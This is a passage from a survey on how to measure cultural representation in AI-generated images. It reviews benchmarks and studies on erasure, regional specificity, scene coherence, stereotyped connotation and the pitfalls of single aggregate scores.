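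The missing beaches don't meet the background conditions for erasure, because beaches have no history of being oppressed. The base knowledge rules out elements that there was no reason to expect. A summary can't erase someone's nationality if the original text never mentioned it, and a request for a Buddhist temple gives no reason to expect a Hindu one. Missingness is therefore an observation about a set and a list, while erasure adds a judgment about history and power.

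Erasure can also happen when a group seems to be represented. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of omission. Either a group doesn't appear at all, or it appears with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. The paper calls only the second kind erasure. By this narrower definition, Assamese women in saris from "mainstream India" might count as erased, while a complete absence of Assamese women would not. Liu and colleagues' definition could include both, so a rate of "erasure" means little unless the evaluator specifies the definition.

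Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, asked members of the public to test Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure before anyone built a measure from it. The definition covers language that disempowers a group by treating people as more alike than they are, and it comes with 12 patterns, such as denying that a group exists, playing down its suffering or conflating it with another.

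The team held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 adults, recruited through flyers and online advertisements without targeting any one community. Participants wrote down examples from their own lives, defined erasure, and sorted sentences as erasure, harmful but not erasure, or not harmful. They then read and criticised Corvi and colleagues' definition. If they had seen it first, they might have repeated it.

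Participants' own ideas mostly agreed with the definition of erasure. One participant, who had said he was Taiwanese, recalled being told "you're a Chinese guy", which matches a pattern on the list. But participants disputed some of the definition's boundaries. They often labelled hostile remarks about white men or straight people as harmful but not erasure, because those groups are dominant. They considered a women-only event to be exclusion, but an event that told trans women to stop "invading" women's spaces to be erasure, because it denied that trans women are women.

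For image evaluation, the most important gap in the definition is that it applies to individual statements, while participants also saw erasure in patterns across many outputs. In one scenario, a system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples. No single story would be a problem, but one participant said it would be erasure if the system made the same assumption "even after prompting 100 times". Seventeen of the 23 participants were between 25 and 34, so the study can't establish how other communities would draw these boundaries, and participants discussed language, not pictures. Still, the study gives evaluators a good reason to examine sets of outputs when they measure erasure.

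### Telling neighbours apart

A specific picture lets someone who knows the area tell the community it shows from neighbouring ones. CUBE's judges asked whether a picture looks Indian, which can't test specificity because a picture of a generic Indian wedding passes whether the prompt asked for a wedding in Assam or Punjab.

A better test is to hide the prompt and ask judges which community the picture shows. Neighbouring communities share clothes, food and buildings, and many real scenes give no clue, so the evaluator should run the same test with real photographs as a baseline. Suppose judges assign 30 of 100 generated pictures of Assamese women to Assam and most of the rest to other parts of India. If they place 60 of 100 real photographs correctly, the model's pictures are recognised half as often as real ones. If they recognise the model's pictures more often than the photographs, the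 model has a different problem. It may be putting every Assamese woman in traditional dress, which makes her easy to place but is a stereotype.

Specificity is difficult to score automatically, partly because names are ambiguous. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of less common cultural things, estimates how well a model represents a thing from the effect of adding details to the prompt. One of its scorers needs no reference pictures, which is useful for things that few people have photographed. Without them, however, it can't distinguish things that share a name, such as *Pongal*, which is both a Tamil harvest festival and a rice dish.

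### Country labels and the supply of judges

Most benchmarks avoid the problem by using countries as their unit. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) defend this proxy in *CULTURALFRAMES* on the grounds that people within a country share a good deal of cultural knowledge. This is reasonable for greetings common across a country, but it works badly for a festival like Nauroz, which some Pakistani participants celebrated and others barely knew. A national average can also hide a complete failure in one region. If a model does well on 95 percent of its pictures of India but gets every picture of the north-east wrong, its national score still looks excellent.

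Finer labels would reveal this, but they leave fewer people qualified to judge. Nayak and colleagues wanted at least 25 annotators per country who were born there, were nationals, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there. They had to drop the residence requirement for China, a country of 1.4 billion people, to find enough annotators on the platform they used. Assam has roughly 2.6 percent of India's population, so a random group of 25 Indians would include nobody from Assam about half the time. To expect three judges from Assam, an evaluator would need around 115 randomly chosen Indians, and more for a single district or religious minority within Assam.

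The disability project went furthest in this direction, with one judge per community. When the leader of the Kenyan blind organisation rated some of the pictures again six months later, agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Most of the changes were only one step on the scale. The researchers argue that the leaders had earned the authority to speak for their communities through months of consultation. That is a good argument for trusting their priorities, but one person's ratings can't show how much members of a community disagree with each other.

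When an evaluator has few judges from a region, judges from anywhere in the country can screen the pictures first. Any Indian judge can reject a picture that doesn't look Indian, so the few judges from Assam need to see only the pictures that pass. A benchmark that does this should report how many people judged each label, because a score for Assam from two judges deserves much less confidence than a score for India from 25.

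## Representation as coherence: whether the parts of an image belong together

A picture can be full of characteristic things, all drawn correctly, and still combine them in a way that members of the culture find absurd. Coherence is whether the elements of an image belong together under a culture's norms, places and times. The South Asian participants whom Qadri and colleagues studied noticed three kinds of failure:

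- Mixed cultural signs, such as Chinese-looking lanterns beside Tamil dress.
- Behaviour that doesn't fit the place. One Pakistani participant objected to what looked like preaching at tombs that people mostly visit as tourists.
- Elements from different periods, such as a custom that has died out in an otherwise modern scene.

The parts of an image can clash even when they all come from a single country. When Kiden and colleagues asked Google's Gemini for an image of a birthday party in Ireland, it produced leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags, which suit St Patrick's Day better than a birthday.

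### Correct objects in the wrong scene

Suppose one picture accurately shows a Paris street in 1900, and another accurately shows a drone above a Paris street today. Moving the drone into the 1900 picture makes that scene impossible, but the two pictures together still contain the same objects, each drawn as well as before. A score that rates each object separately and adds up the results therefore can't change. To detect the fault, an evaluator has to compare the objects with each other or with the setting. This takes much more work, since a picture with 12 elements has 66 pairs to compare.

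In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can make this comparison. They used an image model to insert objects that came into use after 1930, such as golf carts and helicopters, into photographs from 1870 to 1929. After two annotators checked each result, 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs from eight countries remained. The team asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period.

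Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, answered the question about the object correctly for 88 to 96 percent of the pairs, depending on the country. But it rejected the scene in only 22.8 percent of the edited photographs in which it had recognised the object. GPT-4o rejected 73.8 percent, two Gemini 2.5 models just over 91 percent, and people 88.9 percent. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may well do better. Still, validating a model judge only on recognition can miss its failure to notice that an object doesn't belong.

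To check whether the models were rejecting photographs because they looked edited, Park and colleagues also inserted objects that suited the period. The four proprietary models accepted at least 84 percent of the scenes in which they recognised the object.

Missing knowledge may explain some of the errors. On average, the models rejected helicopters 60 percent of the time and traffic cones only 20 percent. On 84 difficult pairs, the team told the models when each object had come into use. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 11 to 93 percent, while Llama's stayed at 5 percent, so Llama apparently couldn't use the dates it was given. The test can't show whether GPT-4o had lacked the dates or already had them and needed only a hint about which object to consider.

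These were real photographs with one deliberate fault each. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić studied generated images. They had a language model list possible anachronisms and vision-language models look for them. This method flagged 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's images set in the nineteenth century and 25 percent of those set in the 1930s, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 75 percent of the time. How good 75 percent is depends on how often the raters saw an anachronism. If they saw one in a fifth of the images, a program that never reported any would agree with them 80 percent of the time.

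### Mixing is not always a mistake

Anachronisms are probably the easiest kind of incoherence to score, because a drone in a scene set in 1900 is wrong in every country. But cultures mix all the time. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ramen shops near the Eiffel Tower. Tamil dress and Chinese lanterns would likewise be unremarkable together on a street in Singapore. An evaluator therefore can't just deduct points for each extra culture in an image.

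Model judges also tend to make mistakes in exactly these pictures. Kim and colleagues showed ten models a dish, either alone or in front of a street or landmark from another part of the world, and asked which country the dish came from. Adding the background lowered accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. On average, about 15 percent of answers switched to the country of whatever the team had added. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, found a similar effect with flags and landmarks. Pasting a small flag or landmark into the corner of a picture lowered accuracy by about 8 percent on average, and using an image model to blend it into the scene lowered accuracy by about 17 percent.

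Such errors would tend to hide incoherence. If a judge labels a bowl of ramen as French because the Eiffel Tower is behind it, everything in the picture seems French, and the judge reports no mismatch.

### CULTIVate: scoring social activities

Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, moved from single objects to activities, where the arrangement of people and things matters more. Their benchmark, CULTIVate, works as follows:

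1. GPT-4o extracted 576 activities in 16 countries from Wikipedia and Cultural Atlas, a guide to national customs. They include greetings, dances, games, meals, weddings and funerals. Each prompt asks for a photorealistic photo of the activity in the country.
2. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each propose up to ten short descriptors of what to expect in each of five categories: background, clothing, objects, interactions and spatial layout. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. When people from seven countries checked a set of descriptors, they marked 90 percent as correct.
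3. A vision-language model describes the generated picture in the same five categories.
4. A program compares the two lists and counts a match when two descriptors are similar enough in meaning.

The alignment score, which is different from alignment metrics such as CLIPScore, is the fraction of expected descriptors that have a match in the picture. The hallucination score is the fraction of descriptors from the picture that match nothing on the expected list. For exaggeration, a language model lists stereotypes of the country, such as red lanterns for China. A program then estimates how strongly each one appears in the picture, subtracts the average for real photographs, and keeps the largest excess. The combined score is

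faithfulness = [alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)] / 3.

For wealthier countries, which Malakouti and colleagues call the Global North, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.40 for alignment, 0.46 for hallucination and 0.10 for exaggeration, which gave it a faithfulness score of 0.61. Its faithfulness score for the Global South was 0.57, and all six models scored lower for the Global South than for the Global North. About half of the 0.61 comes from the exaggeration term. No model's average exaggeration exceeded 0.12, so that term adds nearly the same amount to every model's score.

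To validate the scores, the team asked people from 11 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well pictures showed an activity in their own country. Existing alignment metrics correlated weakly, if at all, with these ratings. The best, PickScore, had a correlation of 0.15, and ImageReward's was slightly negative. For "elephant ant man", an Indonesian version of rock-paper-scissors, CLIPScore gave a higher score to a picture that mistakenly showed real elephants.

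The table gives the correlations for the two vision-language models the team used to describe the pictures, first when each model simply rated the pictures and then as the team added each part of the score.

| Model | Direct rating | Alignment only | With hallucination | With exaggeration too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

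Most of the improvement comes from comparing the picture with a written list of expectations. The other two parts together add 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for the other. With Qwen2.5-VL, the hallucination score made no difference overall, because it improved results for the Global North and worsened them for the Global South. Malakouti and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but gains this small could easily change with another set of pictures.

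When GPT-4o rated the pictures directly, it reached 0.48, about the same as the best combined score. The correlation between two human raters was 0.58. GPT-4o also helped write the descriptors, so the method may work largely by passing a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one. The method is still useful because developers can see from the descriptors what to fix, which they can't see from a bare rating.

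### Why the combined score can reward a muddle

Some descriptors cover relations between things, such as people sitting in a circle. But the program matches descriptors one at a time and never checks whether the matched ones fit together.

In one of Malakouti and colleagues' examples, an Iranian family may eat at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, a cloth on which the food is laid out. A good list of expectations includes both. Suppose it has ten descriptors, five for each way of eating. A coherent picture of a meal on the floor matches five of them, for an alignment of 0.5. A confused picture, with chairs drawn up to the *sofreh* and people on cushions beside a laid dining table, could match all ten, for an alignment of 1. Neither picture would have any hallucinations, so the confused one would get the higher score.

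Real pictures are rarely this bad, but one picture often covers only part of the list. For Global North countries, ten pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 together scored 0.33 higher on alignment than a single picture did on average, probably in part because different pictures showed different versions of an activity. An evaluator could fix the score by sorting the descriptors into versions, comparing the picture with the version it fits best, and counting anything from another version as a possible clash.

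The human ratings can't reveal this weakness either, because raters judged how well a picture showed the activity, which mixes coherence with accuracy and everything else they cared about. A correlation of 0.47 with that judgment is evidence of overall cultural quality, but only indirect evidence of coherence.

### Realism and logical consistency are different things

Visual realism is whether a picture could pass for a photograph. The drone over old Paris may look flawless though it is out of place, while a clumsy drawing of a wedding can have everyone in the right clothes and the right place. In Malakouti and colleagues' ratings, pictures of the Global South were slightly more realistic than those of the Global North (3.31 against 3.15 out of 5) but less faithful (3.04 against 3.28). The differences are small, and more faithful pictures also tended to look more realistic. But an evaluator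 who asks people whether a picture "looks right" won't know whether they are judging its realism or its faithfulness.

In text evaluation, "coherence" usually means that sentences follow from one another without contradiction. A story about a family boating at a gurdwara can be coherent in this sense even though the scenario is unlikely. In their study of AI-written stories in India, Bhagat and colleagues sensibly put logical errors and unlikely scenarios in separate categories.

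### Asking people about coherence directly

Kiden and colleagues asked about coherence as a separate question. They had planned to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural elements, but some of the 34 people in their first workshops, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against a universal test. So the team turned to small groups from Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda.

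For each country, the team generated three Gemini images from each of 13 prompts, on subjects such as breakfast, a typical school and a traditional celebration. This came to 312 images. A researcher from the country and outside evaluators, 16 in all, wrote down what they expected to see and then rated the images. They rated whether each image was coherent, defined on the form as "elements make sense together", by choosing one of five answers from "yes" to "no". Separate questions covered realism, stereotypes, demeaning connotations, satisfaction and emotional reaction. Each group then met to discuss the images.

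On average, people found the images only "somewhat" coherent, and how much they agreed with each other varied widely between groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it was 0.65 in the Kazakh group, 0.16 in the South Korean group and −0.26 in the Swiss group. These numbers are rough because there were so few raters. The images may also have been less varied than they should be, because Gemini sometimes returned suspiciously similar pictures for similar prompts.

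### The Swiss lederhosen

The Swiss group had two French speakers and one German speaker. One image they rated, generated from the prompt "a person in Switzerland", included Bavarian lederhosen. The French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the German speaker gave it 1.

Judging by the discussion, the raters disagreed because the German speaker noticed a mistake that the French speakers missed. Someone who saw only the scores might instead blame an unreliable question or a careless rater. But the German speaker consistently gave lower scores to images that presented southern German culture as Swiss, whereas careless scores would have been scattered over all kinds of images. The reason for the lower scores was also specific, and anyone could check it. Kiden and colleagues suggest that the French speakers missed the mistake because they were less familiar with both central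 Switzerland and Germany.

Averaging hides this knowledge. The mean of the three scores is 3.3, which looks as if all three raters had mild reservations, when two saw little or nothing wrong and one saw a serious error. A majority vote would pass the image. Recruiting more raters could hide the error further. If nine raters who don't recognise the clothes give an average of 4.5 and one who does gives 1, the mean rises to 4.15. An evaluator who drops raters for disagreeing with the rest would remove the only person who noticed the error.

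Not every outlier is an expert, though. Agreement about coherence was also close to zero in the Nigerian group, where the explanation is less clear and some of the disagreement may be noise. Evaluators can partly separate expertise from noise by asking for a reason with every low score, checking the reasons that can be checked, and showing them to the other raters before a second round. If the French speakers lower their scores after hearing about the lederhosen, the first disagreement came from a gap in knowledge. If the German speaker's scores change a lot from one week to the next, it was probably noise. Reporting both rounds would also show how much the discussion changed people's minds.

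### Ratings of stereotypes and demeaning content

The same groups saw stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the images and found about half of those demeaning. Results differed markedly by country. Ugandan evaluators judged 60 percent of their images demeaning, in part because the images showed only rural and poor settings, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. They also thought the grass-thatched huts clashed with the rest of the picture, so a single element could cause problems with both coherence and connotation.

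The Swiss evaluators saw stereotypes in every image but found none demeaning. They explained that the images showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. One Ugandan evaluator feared that the images of Uganda would put tourists off.

Nigerian evaluators judged only 3 percent of their images demeaning, but they also disagreed with each other. For one image of "a person in Nigeria", two men saw nothing demeaning, while the only woman in the group, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, did. In the South Korean group, only the youngest evaluator objected to images that gave people double eyelids, which she connected with the country's harmful preoccupation with looks. Kiden and colleagues suggest that gender and age may explain these differences, but groups of about three people are too small to test this. The French-speaking Swiss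 might change their scores if they learned where lederhosen come from, but it is much less clear what fact could settle whether a picture demeans the person in it.

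## Representation as connotation: what an image implies about people

Two people can agree about everything a picture shows and still disagree about whether it demeans the person in it. Critics describe such cases by separating what a picture literally shows, its denotation, from what else it suggests, its connotation. In *Image-Music-Text*, Barthes (1977) did this with a French advertisement for Panzani pasta. The photograph literally shows packets of pasta, a tin, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom coming out of a half-open string bag. Barthes thought the open bag suggested a return from the market with fresh food to cook at home, and that the tomato, the pepper and the poster's yellow, green and red suggested Italy.

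The two descriptions require different knowledge. Anyone who knows what a tomato is can give the first. The second, that the image suggests Italy, depends on tourist stereotypes familiar to the French, and Barthes thought an Italian would barely notice the suggestion.

An accurate picture can still suggest something false or demeaning. Barthes wrote about a cover of the magazine *Paris-Match* on which a young Black soldier in French uniform salutes, his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. To Barthes, the cover suggested that France was a great empire, that all its sons served it faithfully whatever their colour, and that this soldier's zeal was the best answer to critics of colonialism. The soldier may well have existed and meant his salute. Barthes's point was that such an image leaves out the history without denying any facts, so that an empire people built by particular acts looks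 like part of the natural order. Checking the uniform and the salute for accuracy would miss the suggestion, which comes from using this one man to stand for the empire.

### How repetition creates a suggestion

Other pictures also affect what a picture suggests. In course material on a news photograph from the Vietnam War, the Open University argues that viewers can't get the photograph's whole meaning from the image alone, partly because it was part of a long run of pictures and reports about the war.

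With generated images, the problem can lie entirely in the series of pictures, as it did for the participant who saw only bearded Pakistani men. If 40 percent of the men in a country have beards, a model that chose men at random would produce 20 bearded men in a row about once in 90 million attempts. An evaluator could detect such a series by counting beards, but the count would not show what viewers infer from the pictures, for instance that the country is strict or old-fashioned.

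The roles people play in a set of pictures can have a similar effect. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2025) had ChatGPT write 80 short scenes about judges, pastors, poets and rappers, without names or demographic details, and then illustrate them with DALL-E 3. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Women were the main subject of only four images, all of poets, but they appeared in the background of 60. Seven of the eight non-white main subjects were rappers.

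An evaluator who checked only whether women appeared would have found them in at least three-quarters of the images. Twenty scenes with a white male judge begin to imply something about who can be a judge in a way that one scene does not, especially when the women are mostly onlookers. Ferreira coded the images alone, and the sample is small. The scenes with a slightly negative tone had five non-white rappers and the neutral ones had two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

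### ViSAGe: a checklist of national stereotypes

An evaluator can measure such suggestions on a larger scale by starting from stereotypes that people are known to hold. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) did this in *ViSAGe* for an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the stereotypes from SeeGULL, a collection of nearly 7,000 stereotypes about people from 178 countries, which some of the same researchers had built with help from generative models. Each entry pairs a nationality with a word or phrase, such as Mexicans with "sombrero" or Germans with "practical".

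Practicality is harder to show directly in a picture than a sombrero is. Jha and colleagues therefore asked three annotators whether an image could depict each of the 1,994 different words on the list. Annotators could strongly agree, as for "hat", or agree if a viewer could infer the quality from visual cues, as for "poor" and "fashionable". They could also disagree, strongly disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers kept the 385 words that all three annotators considered visual.

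The team then generated 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, using plain prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality. Annotators saw each image without its nationality, alongside a shuffled list of words. Half the words were visual stereotypes of that nationality, and half were chosen at random from visual words that were not. The annotators selected every word they thought the image depicted and drew a box around the evidence. Three annotators judged each of 40,057 image-word pairs.

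The random words provide a baseline, since a word like "hat" fits many pictures. The main measure is a ratio:

stereotypical tendency = rate of selecting stereotypes / rate of selecting random words.

On average, annotators were three times as likely to select a stereotype as a random word. For Nigerians the ratio was 27. This may sound worse than it is, because the ratio would be the same if annotators selected stereotypes 27 percent of the time and random words 1 percent, or stereotypes 5.4 percent and random words 0.2 percent. For some nationalities, including Togolese and Swedes, annotators selected no random words, so the ratio had no finite value.

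Jha and colleagues also estimated how offensive the images of each nationality were. Images of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia had the highest offensiveness scores as a group, while those of Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese had the lowest. The scores combined how often the stereotypes appeared with SeeGULL's ratings of how offensive the words were, and nobody rated the pictures themselves. A dignified portrait of a poor farmer and a degrading one would both have counted as "poor", with the same score.

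A second experiment tested whether the model still produced stereotyped pictures when the prompt asked for something else. The team compared the default pictures of each nationality with two other sets, one from prompts that added a stereotype and one from prompts that added some other quality. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were more like the stereotyped ones. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" also looked much like pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while pictures of rich and poor Swiss people were easy to tell apart.

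This test is closer to the problem of repetition because it compares whole sets of images. But it can't determine whether the default is demeaning or even false. A default picture would also resemble the "stereotyped" ones if the stereotype were a common, harmless feature such as blond hair.

### What a list of known stereotypes cannot find

The filter for visual words removed four-fifths of the list, including some of its most insulting entries. Annotators mostly thought that an image could not depict "unintelligent", "abusive" or "unemployable", and it is true that nobody can mark the part of an image that shows unemployability. But people worry that a set of pictures will imply these kinds of things about them. Keeping only what annotators could point to made the measurement more reliable but moved it from connotation towards denotation.

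The list is also uneven. It has 63 visual stereotypes for Australians, more than for any other nationality, but only one for each of about 30 nationalities, including Omanis, Ukrainians and Mongolians. These numbers probably reflect what the collection happened to include rather than how heavily each nationality is stereotyped. A model could draw Omanis in a dozen demeaning ways, and the test would check for only one. Near-synonyms can also cause overcounting. Sudanese people have separate entries for "thin", "skinny" and "underweight", so a single feature of a picture can count three times.

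Even a complete list of words would miss suggestions that depend on arrangement. In Ferreira's courtroom scenes, the suggestion comes from who does what across many images and who never appears as the main subject, since neither "woman" nor "onlooker" is a stereotype by itself. Lists organized by nationality also miss stereotypes about groups within a country.

People who examine images without a preset list can identify new categories of harm. Ghosh (2026), in *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, held five focus groups on images of Indian culture and identified exoticism and cultural misappropriation as harms that earlier research had not named. Ghosh also used a sexual-content detector to measure a single connotation. Across 50 Stable Diffusion images per prompt, the average "sexy" score was 0.77 for "woman from Venezuela",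 0.39 for "woman from India" and 0.16 for "woman from the UK". This method doesn't require a list of stereotypes for each country, but it depends on a sound detector. If the detector learned from web pictures that sexualise Latin American women, it might score them higher than other women in the same clothes and pose.

Jha and colleagues warn against using their dataset to declare a model free of stereotypes. A high score on such a dataset is evidence of stereotyping, but a low score may only mean that the dataset leaves out the stereotypes the model reproduces.

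### How a scorer can reward a stereotype

Another way to study connotation without a list is to follow one visible sign across many countries. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, chose traditional dress. The study covers 206 nationalities and five everyday activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each produced one image per combination, or 2,060 in all. (The figures here come from the fifth version of the paper, and earlier versions differ.)

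People wore traditional dress in 28.4 percent of all the images, but in 70.4 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 percent of those for South Asia. In 15.9 percent of the jogging and soccer images, someone wore clothes impractical for the sport. This was more common in images from Gemini, the newer model, than in those from DALL-E 3 (18.2 percent versus 13.6 percent).

These labels are fairly broad. An outfit counted as traditional if it looked traditional, even if it came from a neighbouring country, and a soccer picture counted if even one spectator wore such clothes. The label doesn't mean a picture is demeaning, since plenty of people cook in traditional clothes. The concern is how often the models generated such clothes for some regions, including in pictures of people running.

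Alsudais then examined how three automatic scorers rate these pictures: CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore; ALIGN, a similar model; and GPT-4.1 mini, used as a model judge. The study scored each image against several wordings of its prompt, for a total of 9,270 image-prompt pairs.

With the original prompts, all three scorers gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave them an average of 80.0, compared with 74.4 for the others, although no prompt had asked for traditional dress. The most informative comparison is between two shorter prompts that differ only in whether they name the country, such as "A group of people from [country] jogging" and "A group of people jogging". The table gives the difference in average scores in standard deviations. A positive number means that pictures with traditional or impractical clothes scored higher.

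| Scorer | Traditional, country named | Traditional, no country | Impractical, country named | Impractical, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| ALIGN | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.24 | −0.53 |

For traditional dress, removing the country reversed ALIGN's and GPT-4.1 mini's preferences and weakened CLIP's. For impractical clothes, all three differences became negative, though CLIP's was too small to be statistically significant.

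Alsudais suggests that the scorers use dress as a shortcut for nationality. For the prompt "A group of people from Oman jogging", a picture of Omanis in shorts and running shoes shows everything requested, but probably nothing in it identifies Oman. If the same people jog in long robes, the robes are evidence of the country and only slight evidence against jogging. The second picture can therefore score higher, even if hardly anyone in Oman jogs in robes. Without "from Oman" in the prompt, the robes no longer help the score, and they are still unusual clothes for jogging.

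In a narrow sense the scorer works as intended, since it finds the picture that best fits all the words. But treating this fit as good representation is a mistake, and it could make a model worse. Suppose a model shows traditional dress in 30 percent of its pictures of a country, and its developer generates pictures in pairs and keeps the one that CLIP scores higher. If the difference of 0.47 in the table held among pictures of that country, the picture with traditional dress would score higher in about 63 percent of the pairs where only one picture shows it, and its share would rise from 30 to about 35 percent. Training on the selected pictures and repeating the process could raise the share further.

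That condition matters because the study compares pictures of different countries. Most pictures with traditional dress come from certain regions, and they probably also contain more distinctive buildings, food and landscapes. The scorers may have partly responded to those. A stricter test would change only the clothes in each picture and score both versions.

Some of the traditional dress may come from OpenAI's system rewriting a user's prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. One request for a Saudi couple cooking at home became a request for a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3 percent of the rewritten prompts for images that Alsudais labelled traditional, compared with 16.6 percent for the other images.

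Food accounts for some of this gap. The rewritten prompts for cooking included "traditional" 88 percent of the time, often perhaps to describe the dish, and cooking pictures also had the most traditional dress. The association remains in the sports pictures, where food is not a factor. The word appeared in 23.2 percent of prompts for sports pictures with impractical clothes and 4.7 percent of the rest. But more than three-quarters of DALL-E 3's sports pictures with impractical clothes came from prompts without the word, so removing it from the rewritten prompts would probably reduce the problem without solving it.

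### Can connotation be scored at all?

One objection to any such score is that a picture has no correct connotation to compare it with. In his lecture *Representation & the Media*, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall (1997) criticised the idea that representation reflects or distorts a meaning that was already there. If it did, researchers could measure the gap between the true meaning and the one in the picture. His example was the talks then taking place in Northern Ireland. People were certainly meeting and arguing, but the talks would never have one settled interpretation, and the media's representation of them would become part of their meaning.

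Captions make scoring harder still. In *Rhetoric of the Image* (1977), Barthes argues that every image has several possible meanings and that text helps to fix one of them. An advertisement for preserves showed a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which could have suggested a poor harvest, but the caption, "as if from your own garden", directed readers to a more flattering interpretation. Evaluators usually score generated images without the words that will surround them. A picture of a crumbling street in Lahore would suggest different things in an article about restoring the old city and in one about a failing country.

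Stuart Hall thought that members of a culture share "maps of meaning", without which they could not communicate at all, so meaning is not private or arbitrary. He compared this to a ball, which becomes a football only under rules that people have made up. The comparison also helps the case for scoring images, because a referee can apply the rules of football even though they are conventions, and players who know them usually agree on what counts as a goal.

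An evaluator can survey a community to estimate how many of its members think a picture suggests a particular thing in a particular context, without having to find the picture's one true connotation. How useful the estimate is depends largely on how much the members agree.

Published figures on annotator agreement are scarce, and most don't measure agreement about what an image suggests. In the first stage of ViSAGe, annotators judged whether words were visual, and at least two of the three chose the same label for 71 percent of the words. That is not far above the 62.5 percent expected if three people chose at random among the four main labels. Some of the disagreements were presumably mild, such as "agree" against "strongly agree".

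ViSAGe calculates a word's rate by dividing the number of times annotators selected it by the number of times they were shown it. The rate therefore depends on both how many images show a trait and how many annotators see it there. The rate for "poor" in pictures of Bangladeshis was 0.5, which Jha and colleagues interpret as half the images showing poverty. All three annotators may have seen poverty in half the pictures, which would be a finding about the model. Or only one or two of them may have seen it in every picture, which would be mostly a disagreement among viewers. The team published the annotators' individual responses, so other researchers can tell the two cases apart.

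Agreement between people and software was also low. Jha and colleagues tried an automatic method that generated 50 captions for each image and searched them for stereotypes. In 44.69 percent of cases, the stereotypes it found matched those that annotators were likely to see. It produced "cow" and "elephant" for pictures of Indians that didn't necessarily contain either.

An evaluator also has to decide whose impressions to collect. ViSAGe's annotators identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States, so their choices show what the pictures suggest to US residents. That would be a clear weakness for most parts of representation, because people from a culture know more about it, but for connotation, outsiders may be the best judges of what a picture makes outsiders think. If Barthes was right, a panel of Italians would have missed the Italianness of the pasta advertisement,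 which was obvious to the French. The people depicted can judge whether an outsider's impression is false or demeaning. In Kiden and colleagues' study, for example, Swiss and Ugandan evaluators judged the images of their countries partly by how tourists might react.

High agreement doesn't make an interpretation correct, since people can share a prejudice. Campbell, in *Representation*, gives the example of Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old whom a white police officer shot dead in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Some news organisations used a photograph from Brown's Facebook page in which he stands unsmiling in a tank top and makes a peace sign, and some of them described the gesture as a gang sign. If most of their viewers had believed this, a survey would have found strong agreement that the photograph suggested a gang member, but the viewers would still have been wrong about the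 gesture.

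## How a single score distorts benchmark results

Group shares, accuracy, missing elements, specificity, coherence and connotation all need different measurements, but many benchmarks still end with one number per model. The appeal is obvious, since anyone choosing between two models wants to know which is better. The number can mislead them in four ways:

- An average contains weights that nobody has stated or defended.
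- A part that is easy to measure stands in for the others.
- Qualities of single pictures get mixed up with qualities of whole sets.
- Readers compare studies that measured different things because both used the word "representation".

### Weights hidden in an average

Imagine that two models get the following scores, where 1 is best. The last three columns show the average under different weights.

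| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Connotation | Equal weights | Accuracy doubled | Connotation doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.725 |

Suppose image model A draws the right clothes and buildings but tends to make people look poor or backward, while model B makes more mistakes with the details but portrays people better. The same images can put A ahead, put B ahead, or produce a tie, depending on how a single score weights accuracy and portrayal. A costume historian might reasonably prefer A, and a charity designing a poster might prefer B.

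Weighting the measures equally is also a choice, because it treats losing 0.1 on connotation as exactly as bad as losing 0.1 on accuracy. If accuracy and coherence split the remaining weight equally, A scores higher when connotation has less than a third of the total weight, and B scores higher when it has more. Reporting how the ranking depends on that weight would tell readers much more than reporting 0.70 for both.

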